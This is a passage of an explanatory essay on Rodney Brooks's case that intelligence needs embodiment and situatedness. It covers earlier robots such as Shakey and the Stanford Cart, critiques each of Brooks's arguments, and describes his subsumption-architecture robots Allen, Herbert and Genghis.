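# Embodiment and situatedness in artificial agents: Brooks's argument for a body, and what makes a simulated environment faithful

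## Agents, environments and the robots Brooks was reacting against

Embodiment and situatedness are two conditions that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed for intelligent machines. An embodied machine has a physical body, and its actions immediately affect what its own sensors detect. A situated machine continually senses and acts on its surroundings instead of working on a description of them. Between 1985 and 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that intelligence needs both. Theorists of software agents, including Michael Wooldridge, kept the requirement for situatedness but dropped the one for a body. The two positions lead to different standards for how closely a simulated environment has to match a real one.

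Brooks was arguing against a way of building robots that AI laboratories had followed since the late 1960s. Describing it requires a few terms, and a household thermostat illustrates nearly all of them.

### The basic terms

An agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it without step-by-step human direction. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, in the section *Agents Situated in Environments*, counts a thermostat as a simple agent, along with mobile robots and programs that act in a purely computational environment. The thermostat's environment is the room. Its sensor, which takes in information, is a thermometer. Its actuator, which changes something outside the agent, is the switch that turns the heater on and off.

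A percept is what the sensor delivers, and it can be wrong. A lamp under the thermostat can make the percept 24 degrees while the room is at 17, so the heater stays off and the room stays cold. The robots below all had some version of this problem.

Suppose the thermostat is digital and stores its last reading. The stored number is a representation, an internal state that stands for something outside. A symbol is a representation that a program can combine with others by rules. For example, "window open" and "heater on" could be symbols in a rule that shuts the heater off. A world model is a larger structure of representations that an agent uses to represent or predict its environment. The basic thermostat has no world model, but a more expensive thermostat might store how fast the house cools at night and work out that the heating must start at 5:40 for the bedroom to be warm by 7:00.

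A more elaborate thermostat might read a thermometer in every room, build a thermal map of the house, compute the day's heating schedule from the map, and then run the schedule. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) calls this design, the standard robot architecture of the time, sense-model-plan-act. If somebody opens a window after the map is finished, the schedule relies on an outdated map until the next round of sensing. This hardly matters in a house, which cools slowly. A robot in a corridor full of people has to respond much faster, but *New Approaches to Robotics* (Brooks, 1991) reports that one pass through the cycle could often take a robot of this design one to five minutes or more.

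### Shakey

The best-known robot of this design was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed from 1966 to 1972. It was an electronics rack on wheels, with no arm. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, lists its sensors as a television camera and an optical range-finder on a movable head, and "cat-whisker" wires around the edge that registered bumps. Shakey sent pictures by radio to a mainframe with less than a megabyte of memory, which did the computing and radioed commands back.

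The software was built around a world model written in formal logic. Raphael, Duda and colleagues print all 170 statements of the model in their final report for 1970–71, *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*. `AT(ROBOT,7,5)` put the robot at a point on a floor plan measured in feet. `INROOM(BOX2,RCLK)` put a box in the room with the clock on the wall, and `PUSHABLE(BOX2)` recorded that the robot could move it. Other statements covered doors, walls, the tilt of the camera and the probable error in the robot's own position. The error estimate grew with every movement. Once it passed a set limit, the robot photographed a nearby doorjamb or corner and recalculated its position.

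Keeping such a model accurate is hard even when only the robot moves. If the robot rolls away from a box, its coordinates change, and any statement that it is next to the box becomes false. The SRI team made each action routine responsible for updating a short list of basic facts, such as location. With every other statement, the system stored a record of the basic facts it depended on. When a program looked up a statement and one of those facts was gone, the system deleted the statement.

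The planning program, STRIPS, worked on these statements and never on a camera image. Each thing the robot could do appeared in STRIPS as an operator with three parts. For going through a door they were, in plain words:

- Preconditions: the robot is in room X and next to the door, the door joins X to Y, and nothing blocks it on either side.
- Statements to delete: the robot's old coordinates, its old room, and whatever it was next to.
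- Statements to add: the robot is in room Y and next to the door.

STRIPS started from the goal and looked for an operator that would add it to the model. If any of the operator's preconditions did not yet hold, they became new goals, and STRIPS worked backward in this way to the present situation. In an example from Raphael and colleagues, an experimenter types an order to use box 2 to block a certain door of the clock room. Blocking the door requires the robot to be in the clock room, which requires going through a door, which requires standing next to that door. The robot begins two rooms away, so the plan has five steps: go to a door, pass through, go to another door, pass through, and push the box into place.

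Raphael and colleagues describe a run, not yet carried out, in which the experimenters put an extra box in the robot's path halfway through. A vision routine was supposed to measure the box from the camera picture and enter it in the model as BOX3, and the program supervising the plan was supposed to find another route through the computer room. The design could therefore cope with surprises, but only narrowly. The model listed the contents of every room but one as fully known, and the extra box was placed in the one exception. Brooks adds that in Shakey's experiments a "gremlin" would sneak in and move a block, usually once in a run of many hours. The robot did not perceive the move, and at most it detected later that the world had changed, if the change affected what it was doing.

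Shakey's rooms were designed to make objects and walls easy for the robot to detect. Nilsson's collection describes the early environment as "real, but contrived". The team painted the blocks a uniform red, grey or white, so that the camera could pick out their edges and the range-finder still got a reflection. Evenly spaced fluorescent lights nearly eliminated shadows. The floor tiles had no markings visible to the camera, and a dark moulding along the foot of the walls gave a sharp line where wall met floor. In *Shakey*, a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Peter Hart recalls that the team knew how limited the robot's senses were and designed a correspondingly simple world for it. Brooks pointed out that, twenty years later, nobody had demonstrated a mobile robot that matched all of Shakey's performance in an ordinary office.

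Shakey was also very slow. Edward Feigenbaum, in the same retrospective, guesses that it covered less than a kilometre in its whole working life. Brooks says that Shakey and its successors spent most of their processing time on perception and building the model, and comparatively little on planning and acting. Some of the slowness was due to the hardware of 1970, and computers were about to become thousands of times faster, so slowness alone is weak evidence against the design. The dependence on paint and lighting is stronger evidence against it, because a faster computer running the same vision routines on a cluttered desk would still have produced a bad outline.

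### The Stanford Cart

Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart followed the same design but sensed its surroundings very differently. It was a robot the size of a card table, with a television camera and a radio link to a remote computer. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes its cycle. The camera slid along a 50-centimetre track and took about nine pictures. One routine picked some 30 distinctive patches out of one picture, and another searched for the same patches in the rest. The program calculated each patch's position in three dimensions from the way it shifted between pictures. The world model was little more than these points, and Moravec treated each one as a small sphere to steer around. The planner drew a path to the destination that kept well clear of all the spheres, the Cart rolled forward about a metre, and the cycle repeated.

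Each metre took 10 to 15 minutes. A worthwhile obstacle course was at least 15 metres long, so a run lasted three to five hours, and the video system's battery lasted five at most. Moravec completed three full runs, two indoors and one outdoors. The indoor runs went nearly perfectly, although he had to stop one just short of a narrow gap because the battery was failing. Two further indoor attempts ended early when the program failed to detect an obstacle.

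The Cart's cycle was too slow to keep up with changing sunlight, even in an outdoor scene where nothing else moved. Shadows shifted by up to half a metre between one move and the next, and their sharp edges were the kind of feature the program tended to track. The Cart's estimate of its own position drifted, and the program entered the same obstacles into its model twice in different places and marked a clear path as blocked. After a restart, the Cart drove into a cardboard icosahedron.

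Brooks groups the Cart with Shakey as a robot that worked in a mostly static environment, engineered for it "to some degree at least". The Cart's surroundings were mostly static, but calling them engineered is a stretch, since it drove among chairs, a potted cypress and general debris, and did worst with the tidy shapes that Shakey depended on. It never failed to detect a chair in front of it, but it missed clean white cardboard solids about half the time because their blank surfaces had nothing for it to track. Moravec also traced much of the outdoor failure to what he called, in retrospect, a trivial bug. When he fixed it and reran the program on the recorded pictures, nearly all the position errors disappeared. The Cart is therefore decent evidence that a robot could build a usable model of a messy room in 1980, but poor evidence that it could do so while anything in the room was moving.

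### The blocks world

Few AI researchers of the period had a robot. Brooks observes that sense-model-plan-act removed the need for one. If perception would eventually produce a model of the world, researchers could write that model by hand and work on planning. Most of them modelled the blocks world, a real or imaginary table-top of simple solids that a program had to recognise, discuss or stack.

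There were respectable reasons for choosing a blocks world. In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explains that a person's use of language can't be separated from the rest of what the person knows, but nobody could give a program all of that knowledge. He therefore chose a few blocks, a box and a toy robot arm, a world small enough for the program to know a great deal about it. His argument is about how to study language, and it holds whether or not a camera could ever supply the facts about the blocks.

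In 1963 Lawrence Roberts, at MIT, showed a program that turned a photograph of blocks into a clean line drawing and matched the drawing to stored shapes. Later, in a demonstration called the copy-demo, an MIT system examined a stack of white wooden blocks against a black background and used a robot arm to build a copy. Brooks thinks these successes misled the field. Since one program could see and handle blocks, it seemed safe to assume that any program that reasoned about blocks could be connected to the real world without great difficulty. But Roberts had carefully controlled his lighting and chosen his background, and the copy-demo would have failed on curved objects or rough textures. In 1991, after almost thirty years of work, Brooks knew of no program that could extract lines as clean as Roberts's from a single natural image.

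Researchers also ran out of problems to study in the blocks world, because there was little to do in it except stack blocks. Some added friction and balance, but their solutions were too specialised to apply elsewhere. Others moved to domains that sounded more interesting but had the same simple structure. A larger group began writing down everyday knowledge by hand, still without connecting their systems to sensors.

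### Situated without a body, and the reverse

A robot can have a body and still stop responding to its surroundings, as Shakey did while STRIPS searched for a plan. Brooks therefore treats situatedness and embodiment as separate ideas, and he gives an example of each without the other.

An airline reservation system is situated but has no body. It handles thousands of requests per second, and its answers change as its database changes, but it interacts with its environment only by sending and receiving messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of the kind used around 1991 has a body but is not situated. It takes up space, and its motors must correct for gravity and for noise in the system, but it runs through a fixed series of movements without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it. It would make the same movements if a chair hung where the car door should be.

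A thermostat comes close to being both embodied and situated, since the heat it switches on changes the reading on its own thermometer. This does not count against Brooks, who claims only that intelligence requires these properties, so something can have them without being intelligent.

Alan Turing considered giving an intelligent machine a body long before Brooks did, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper he wrote in 1947 or 1948 that was not published until 1970. Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels, and controlling the result from a large computer at a distance. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to start with a brain that had more or less no body and to try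 it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Early AI researchers worked on much of that list, though few of the field's founders can have read the paper.

Brooks argues that an agent needs a body in the physical world, but in agent theory it needs only a physical or software environment that it can sense and act on.

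## Brooks's case that intelligence needs a body in the world

In the early 1980s, Brooks was himself publishing on planning and symbolic reasoning, according to *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a historical review of Brooks's paper of the same title. He later told an interviewer that insects had made him doubt this approach. They fly around and find their way with about a hundred thousand neurons, and he could not believe that they did so by complex symbolic mathematics.

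Brooks made his case in three papers. He wrote *Intelligence without Representation* in 1986 and 1987, but it did not appear until 1991, the same year as *Intelligence without Reason*. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) presents the dispute as one between two hypotheses. The first, the symbol system hypothesis, which he cites from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, states that intelligence operates on a system of symbols. On this view, perception delivers symbols to a central reasoner, which handles them the same way whatever they stand for, so only a human observer needs to know that `BOX2` is a box.

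Brooks's alternative is the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. Such a system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Typed input does not count, even though a keyboard is a physical device, presumably because whoever types a description has already done the perceiving. Brooks also reports, from experience in his laboratory, that the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades" once a team commits to grounding. This claim is independent of the hypothesis, which does allow representations.

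Brooks's reasons amount to four arguments, though he never set them out in numbered steps. Only one of them would prove that intelligence needs a body, if it worked.

### Evolutionary time

Brooks starts with a timeline of life on Earth. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and photosynthetic plants about a billion years later. The first fish and other vertebrates arrived around 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. Humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago. They invented agriculture 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, and expert knowledge is only a few centuries old. Some of these dates are off (farming is closer to 12,000 years old), but the argument depends only on the proportions. Writing has existed for less than one part in 700,000 of the history of life.

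The argument runs:

1. Evolution took about three billion years to produce animals that could move around a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.
2. Starting from such animals, it produced language, reasoning and expert knowledge in a small fraction of that time.
3. The longer evolution took to produce an ability, the harder that ability is to build.
4. Therefore reasoning is fairly simple to build once a system can perceive and react, and researchers should work on perceiving and reacting first.

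The argument depends almost entirely on treating the time evolution took as a measure of difficulty. Evolution had no goal of producing reasoning, so the delay could have had other causes. Brooks himself is wary of using evolution as a guide to engineering. In *Intelligence without Reason*, he says that evolution patched animals together from whatever already worked, that nervous systems probably contain many vestigial structures, and that copying them may be a distraction.

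Brooks also considers another reading of the same dates, that progress sped up because evolution had finally produced symbols. If so, symbols were the key invention, and AI researchers can skip the first three billion years and start with them. Brooks replies that mobile robots built around symbols perform worse than physically grounded ones, because symbols designed without careful grounding do not fit the robot's sensors and actuators. This may be a good reply, but it relies on how robots performed in the 1980s, and the evolutionary timetable fits both readings equally well.

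Brooks credits Moravec with an eloquent version of the evolutionary case, and Moravec had better biological evidence for it. In an appendix to his 1980 thesis, Moravec compares separate branches of the evolutionary tree. No plant or stationary animal has imaging eyes or a complex nervous system. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, but their fast-moving relatives, octopuses and squid, have good eyes and large brains. Their last common ancestor with mammals was a worm-like creature with a few neurons, so the two groups developed these features independently. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl from several sides, then grips the bowl with some tentacles and the cork with another, and pulls. Birds are another separate case. His explanation is that a moving animal meets so many different situations that general methods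 serve it better than specialised ones.

Moravec's comparison is stronger than Brooks's timetable because it does not depend on how long any step in evolution took. He also concludes more modestly that mobility may mark "one route" to intelligence in machines, which is about as much as the evolutionary evidence can support. That evidence gives a laboratory a reason to begin with moving robots, but it can't show that every other starting point fails.

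Brooks told a parable to explain the risk of starting with adult human reasoning. As Jordanous retells it, a group of researchers trying to build flying machines in the 1890s travels forward in time and flies on a 1980s airliner. They return convinced that flight is possible and start copying exactly what they saw, without understanding what keeps the plane in the air. Brooks thought that AI researchers who tried to reproduce adult human reasoning were in the same position.

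### Abstraction

Brooks had complained that researchers in the blocks world wrote the program's world model by hand. In *Intelligence without Representation* he generalized this complaint, using a chair as his example. A planning program might represent a chair as `(CAN (SIT-ON PERSON CHAIR))` and `(CAN (STAND-ON PERSON CHAIR))`. Real chairs vary in size, shape, material and softness, and no vision program of the time could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary picture. Yet those two statements may be all a program needs to solve a standard puzzle, in which a hungry person sits in a room with bananas hanging just out of reach. The program searches through possible actions and finds that the person should move the chair, stand on it and take the bananas.

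The program received a researcher's description of the room instead of perceiving the room itself. The researcher had kept a handful of concepts and left out everything that did not matter, such as the colour of the walls and the weight of the chair. What to keep depends on the task. Brooks points out that a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what would be little help in deciding whether the bananas were rotten.

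1. A planning program receives its problem as a short list of symbols.
2. A person produced that list by deciding which features of the scene mattered for the task.
3. Making that decision is the hard part of the problem, and searching for a plan afterwards is comparatively easy.
4. Therefore a program that solves the symbolic version has shown little intelligence, and an intelligent system would have to derive the description from its own sensors.

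Brooks used MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, to show what goes wrong when a program has only symbols. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections well, but it had no model of what a human being is. If a user reported that a patient had a ruptured aorta and was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause. It depended on a doctor to decide beforehand that the patient had an infection.

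A defender of the planning program can argue that a vision program will one day supply the description, as in the blocks-world division of labour. Brooks objected that this assumes the robot will perceive the same things as the person who wrote the description. He used the term Merkwelt, borrowed from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, for the world as a particular creature perceives it.

Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, illustrates the idea with a tick, which picks out only butyric acid from everything in its surroundings. He denied that all creatures live in a single world with a single space and time. A fly's eye divides the scene into fewer places than a human eye does, so the fly's world has less detail. Uexküll was writing against biologists who saw animals as machines, and he might have objected to applying his term to robots, but it suits them well.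 A robot with a ring of twelve sonars, such as one that Brooks's group built, receives twelve distances, none of them labelled "chair", so a planner that expects chairs as input has nothing to work on.

Uexküll paired the Merkwelt with a Wirkwelt, everything a creature brings about, and held that the two together make up its environment. The Wirkwelt would have strengthened Brooks's argument. A chair is something to stand on only for a creature that can climb, and is an obstacle for a robot on wheels, so the useful description depends on what the robot can do as well as what it can sense.

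Brooks also objected that researchers derived their descriptions from introspection, which is a poor guide to how people perceive or store knowledge. He points out that most people never notice the blind spot in each eye. He also describes TOB, a brain-damaged patient whom McCarthy and Warrington studied. TOB could talk about a dolphin's habitat and its role in the US military when he saw a picture of one, but when asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was either a fish or a bird. This is hard to explain if the brain keeps its knowledge of dolphins in one place, under one symbol, as the programs did.

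Brooks's most important claim here is that choosing the description is the hard part. If a separate vision program could supply good descriptions for any task, dividing the work this way would be harmless. But even if Brooks is right, his argument requires only that a system do its own perceiving. The truly intelligent program he described would study the photograph of the room, work out the description and solve the problem, all of which it could do without a body.

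### Validation

Brooks gives two reasons in *Intelligence without Reason* for considering embodiment critical. One concerns how researchers can test whether their designs work.

1. A designer who simulates or simply assumes a robot's sensors and actuators also decides, knowingly or not, what will go wrong with them.
2. Designers are bad at predicting which problems will matter.
3. A physical robot in an ordinary room encounters the real problems, including those that its designer did not foresee.
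4. Therefore only an agent with a body is fully validated as able to deal with the real world.

The argument depends on the premise about designers' predictions, which Brooks supports from experience. He says that once there is a physical robot, situations that seem to call for symbolic puzzle-solving tend not to arise, and problems of perception and action that seemed trivial become major obstacles. A researcher with a robot can no longer argue in a conference paper that the simulated sensors are realistic. Brooks says this leaves "no room for cheating", by which he means self-deception, though he concedes in a footnote that a specially simplified room can make it possible again.

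The same problem affects how researchers choose topics. Brooks uses the word "puzzlitis" for the habit of proving that a system is general by finding the most obscure case it can solve. Such cases are usually unlikely to occur in practice, and the machinery for handling them makes the system more complicated and less robust. He wants researchers to work on the puzzles that come up naturally when a robot is running.

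Brooks required his own robots to work at roughly human speed in rooms that nobody had modified for them. They had to keep working when visitors or cleaners walked through, when somebody moved the furniture or changed the lighting, and when their sensors drifted out of calibration. Shakey, which worked among painted blocks and carefully placed lights, would have failed nearly all of these conditions.

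This is good advice about testing, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a body. Under this advice, a designer who claims that an agent can cope with the physical world should test it there. A designer who claims only that an agent can handle airline bookings could follow the same advice by connecting it to a live reservation system. How far a simulation can replace the physical test depends on whether designers can learn which problems to simulate.

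### Grounding

Brooks's other explicit reason concerns meaning, and it is the one that would make a body necessary. Suppose a program stores the statement that a lemon is a sour yellow fruit. The symbol for "lemon" is linked to symbols for "sour", "yellow" and "fruit". The program may also store that yellow is a colour and sour is a taste, and so on through an entire encyclopedia, but each addition only links symbols to more symbols.

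1. If a symbol in a program has only its links to other symbols, its meaning for the program depends on theirs.
2. Those symbols depend on further symbols in the same way.
3. The chain must end in something other than a symbol, or none of the symbols will mean anything to the program.
4. Only sensing and acting in the physical world can end the chain.
5. An intelligent system's internal states must mean something to the system itself.
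6. Therefore an intelligent system needs a body in the physical world.

Brooks attributes the point about encyclopedias to a 1991 paper by Smith, directed at a project by Lenat and Feigenbaum to write down everyday knowledge for a computer. His own view is that for an agent that does not continually perceive the world and take part in it, "Everything is random symbols." He holds that any internal system, symbolic or not, needs this involvement in the world, so a designer could not avoid the need by replacing the logic with something else.

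Brooks also cites Mark Johnson, who argued in 1987 that much of language is metaphor drawn from physical experience. English speakers talk about grasping an idea, for instance, or prices rising. If Johnson is right, even abstract vocabulary goes back to having hands and standing upright. This is evidence about how human concepts developed, and it suggests that a machine without a body might have trouble with them, though it could conceivably have other concepts.

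Brooks anticipates the objection that the human mind, too, may at some level of description work only on internal signals, cut off from what those signals are about. He replies that AI researchers tend to think of the brain as an electrical device wired to the senses and muscles, but that it also exchanges messages with the rest of the body through "a soup of hormones". He concludes only that the mind's connection to the world is so strong and varied that this picture of an isolated mind "may not be correct", which is cautious for an argument that has to show a body is necessary.

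The argument depends on the claim that only *physical* sensing and acting can end the chain. Many people would accept that the chain must end somewhere outside the symbols, but ruling out a software environment, such as files that a program can read, change and delete, takes a further step. Brooks does not argue for that step separately. He did not need it against his targets, which were programs with no continuing contact with any environment.

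### The four slogans and Simon's ant

*Intelligence without Reason* summarizes the new approach under four headings, each with a slogan. The slogan for embodiment, "The world grounds regress", states the grounding argument in brief. The other three slogans give less support to the claim that intelligence needs a body.

Brooks's slogan for situatedness is "The world is its own best model". Unlike a stored model, the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough can consult the world instead. Brooks illustrates the kind of representation this allows with Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game. A conventional program would give each bee it met a permanent name, such as Bee-27, and keep track of it. Pengi represents only the bee that is chasing it now, whether or not the same bee chased it two minutes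 ago. Pengi has no body, so Brooks's own example suggests that software can follow this slogan as well as a robot can.

Brooks's slogan for intelligence is "Intelligence is determined by the dynamics of interaction with the world". He means that a robot's competence comes partly from its surroundings, the way its sensors transform signals, and its physical contact with things, as well as from its computer. He traces a similar idea to Herbert Simon's description of an ant on a beach in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of Simon's 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*.

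Simon describes an ant heading home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It turns aside to climb a steep ridge at an easier angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon says that someone who saw the drawing without a label might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or a boat sailing upwind among islands. The path's complexity comes from the beach, since the ant has only a general sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. Simon proposes that a machine of the same size, with similar senses and means of movement and a few simple rules, would behave much like the ant.

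He then claims that people, viewed as behaving systems, are also quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of their behaviour largely reflects their environment. He limits the discussion to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Brooks complains that within two pages Simon had reduced the study of human behaviour to puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

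Simon moved from the ant on the beach to puzzles because he thought the ant's internal make-up hardly mattered to its large-scale behaviour, so a machine built quite differently could reproduce it. He treated a student's search for a geometry proof as another path through a difficult landscape. The ant is good evidence that behaviour depends on surroundings, and Simon used it to support studying thought without the body. Brooks could fairly reply that Simon's machine still needs the ant's size, senses and way of moving, since a bird with the same destination would fly over the pebble in the ant's path.

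The last slogan, for emergence, is "Intelligence is in the eye of the observer". A traditional designer combines functions such as perception and planning and hopes that they will produce competent behaviour, whereas Brooks combines behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or standing up. An observer who sees these behaviours working together may say that the robot is planning, although no component does any planning. For example, one of his robots had no map, but it seemed to visitors to have one because it found its way back to its starting point.

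Taken literally, this slogan is hard to reconcile with the physical grounding hypothesis. If a system is intelligent because of how its total behaviour appears to an observer, then a program without a body would be intelligent if it behaved intelligently enough. To exclude such a program, Brooks would have to say either that it can't exist, which is a prediction, or that its behaviour would be meaningless to the program itself, which brings back the grounding argument.

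### What Brooks thought would settle the matter

Brooks left his case to be judged on the evidence. He quoted Simon's remark that the symbol system hypothesis is empirical, and said the same was true of physical grounding. A year later he wrote of his whole programme, "Whether I am right or not is an empirical question." He expected several approaches to continue side by side until researchers could see which had been more successful.

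Brooks openly acknowledged that both his approach and traditional AI relied on hope. Traditional AI researchers had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple domains and hoped to extend it to messy ones, while his group had shown simple tasks carried out reliably in messy surroundings and hoped to progress to sophisticated ones. Neither side could guarantee that its results would generalise. He used the elephant in the title of his 1990 paper to ask for patience, since an elephant's inability to play chess is no reason for researchers to ignore what it can do.

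Brooks thought his approach could be extended to cover all of human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge in machines that dealt with a complex enough world, without anyone programming them in. Some colleagues suggested that he was exaggerating to pull people towards a sensible compromise, with reasoning programs added on top of reactive robots, but he denied it.

Successful robots can show that a body and a suitable design are enough for some degree of intelligence, but they cannot prove that nothing else would do. A single intelligent machine without a body would refute the claim that a body is necessary. Brooks recognised the general difficulty of proving necessity. After reviewing how differently human brains and AI programs organise knowledge, he wrote that "we cannot make assumptions of necessity under either approach", and that for some time the best anyone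 could do was to show that an approach was sufficient to produce interesting intelligence. By that standard, his evidence in 1991 consisted of what his robots could do.

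## How Brooks's robots worked and what they showed

By 1990 Brooks's group at MIT had about ten mobile robots, and nearly all used a design he called the subsumption architecture. He introduced it in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) credits the design with setting off "a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots.

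Brooks divided the robot's controller by task. Each layer runs all the way from sensors to motors and does one job, such as avoiding obstacles. The designer builds the lowest layer, debugs it on the robot and never alters it again, then adds each further layer on top in the same way. The robot therefore works at some level once the first layer is finished, whereas a sense-model-plan-act robot can do nothing until every stage works.

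### Machines, wires and messages

Each layer consisted of small modules, and each module was a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked, and a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. Brooks's modules also had timers and a few registers, which store values. Depending on its state, a module might wait for a message or for a timer to run out, do a calculation, choose between two next states, or send a result. None of the modules he had written by 1986 needed more than sixteen states.

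Wires carry messages between the modules, and the designer fixes the wiring in advance. A message is a small number, usually 8 or 16 bits long, though on some robots it is a single bit. The number 90 carries no label marking it as an angle or a distance, but it works as an angle if the sending module computes angles and the receiving module turns the wheels by whatever number arrives. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites the old one even if the module has not read it. Messages often get lost this way, but this does little harm as long as fresh sensor readings keep arriving.

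A higher layer can read the values on a lower layer's wires, and it can take control by interfering with them in two ways:

- Suppression acts on a module's input. The higher layer's message replaces the usual one, and the module handles it as if it had come from the usual source.
- Inhibition acts on a module's output. It blocks the module's messages and puts nothing in their place.

Both effects are temporary. In the 1986 version, the designer set how long each one lasted. On later robots, Brooks shortened this to two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of them, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it failed or had nothing to send, the lower layer regained control almost at once.

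Brooks's layered control takes very little computing. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four one-bit proximity sensors each, ran three layers on one chip of 256 logic gates. One layer chased moving objects and another stopped the car before it hit anything. Together they made the car follow an object at a short distance, though neither layer contained a rule for doing so.

### Allen

The first subsumption robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with a ring of twelve sonars that fired every second. The program ran on a separate computer, linked to the robot by radio.

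Allen's lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything. It treated each sonar return as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. Suppose one wall is 1 metre to the robot's left and another is 2 metres to its right. In arbitrary units, the left wall pushes with strength 1 and the right wall with strength 1/4, so the total is a push of 3/4 to the right. Halfway between the walls, the two pushes cancel. If the total push passed a threshold, the robot moved in the direction of that push. A separate reflex stopped the robot whenever something was directly ahead while it was rolling forward.

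The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading, added the repulsive force from the lowest layer, and sent the result to the motors. This command suppressed the lowest layer's command to move away, but the halting reflex kept working.

The third layer made Allen explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, this layer inhibited the wandering, looked for a distant place that seemed reachable, and sent a heading towards it. Because the second layer adjusted every heading to avoid obstacles, the robot often strayed from the third layer's heading. The third layer therefore tracked the robot's actual movements from the rotation of its wheels and sent corrected headings.

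Suppose Allen is making for a corner 5 metres away and, after 2 metres, a person steps into its path, slightly to the right of centre. The modules in the 1986 paper would respond roughly as follows:

1. The sonars register a close object ahead, and the collision module sends a halt message. The robot stops.
2. The motor modules report how far the wheels have turned. They ignored new headings during the move, but now they can accept one.
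3. The exploring layer adds the report to its running total, which leaves 3 metres to go, and sends a new heading for the corner.
4. The second layer adds the push from the person to that heading. The sum points to the left of the person, and the robot sets off that way.
5. The wheel counts now put the robot to the left of its original line. The exploring layer works out a heading from the new position, and once the person is too far away to matter, the robot goes almost straight to the corner.

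No module represents a person, and a filing cabinet in the same place would have had the same effect. When a sonar error led Allen to choose a goal on the far side of a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall usually cancelled out, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds the exploring layer detected that the robot was idle and searched for another destination.

The physical robot took detours when people walked in front of it, but it still reached its goal, sometimes by squeezing between closely spaced obstacles. With only the lowest layer running, it sat in an open space until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. It ran for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without a collision. Brooks adds that the people it had to avoid were "careful to move slowly", and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might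 have caused a collision. Shakey could not have done any of this, but a few hours among slow-moving people is a light test.

The exploring layer was also unfinished because its vision module, which Brooks meant to find open corridors with a pair of cameras, was not ready. The physical robot instead used a sonar routine that picked the most distant point in the room. Brooks also ran the same control system on a simulated robot. The simulation included errors of up to 5 per cent in every turn and forward movement, and its sonar beams could bounce off several walls. For the simulated runs with the exploring layer, he replaced the vision module with one that supplied exact descriptions of two corridors. He criticised this kind of ready-made description in other people's planning programs, but here it only stood in for the unfinished module.

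### Herbert

Allen's layers exchanged messages constantly. Jonathan Connell, who programmed a later robot called Herbert for his doctorate, removed all messages between behaviours. Each behaviour received input only from sensors, and a network with fixed priorities determined which one controlled the motors. Connell also designed Herbert to store nothing for longer than three seconds.

Herbert's task was to wander around offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back to where it started. It had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a compass, an arm with sensors on the hand, and a laser scanner that measured distances of up to about 12 feet across a 60-degree field of view. Twenty-four slow processors shared the work, and copper wires connected the modules.

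The behaviours exchanged no messages and had almost no memory, so they had to coordinate through the robot's surroundings and its own body. The routine that recognised cans drove the robot until its arm was lined up with one, but could not signal this to the arm. Instead, the arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started the search when the wheels stopped. When the arm located a can, it moved the hand until there was one finger on each side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.

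No step depended on a record of the step before, so a person could put a can directly into Herbert's hand and the robot would grip it and retract the arm as usual. The design also let the arm adapt to many different cluttered desktops. But a robot built this way can't tell whether it stopped for a can or for some other reason, so its arm would presumably sometimes search an empty space.

Herbert found its way back without a map. It had rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which rules applied. It looked for a can while its fingers were open and headed home once they were closed around one. Herbert therefore didn't need to store a record that it had finished the first half of the task.

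Brooks reports that Herbert reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked up cans more than 100 times, and navigated reliably for many hours. It completed the whole task, from setting out to returning with a can, in "one finale". The main obstacle was the hardware, because chips worked loose in their sockets at least once every 15 minutes on average. There is fairly good evidence for each part of the task but very little for the whole. Even the figure for pickups is hard to interpret without the number of failed attempts.

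### Genghis

Genghis was a six-legged robot that weighed 1 kilogram. It had 12 motors, 12 force sensors, six infrared sensors that detected body heat, two whiskers and an inclinometer, which measures tilt. Brooks lists what its layers added, in order:

1. Stand up.
2. Walk, without using any sensors.
3. Use the force sensors to adapt to rough ground.
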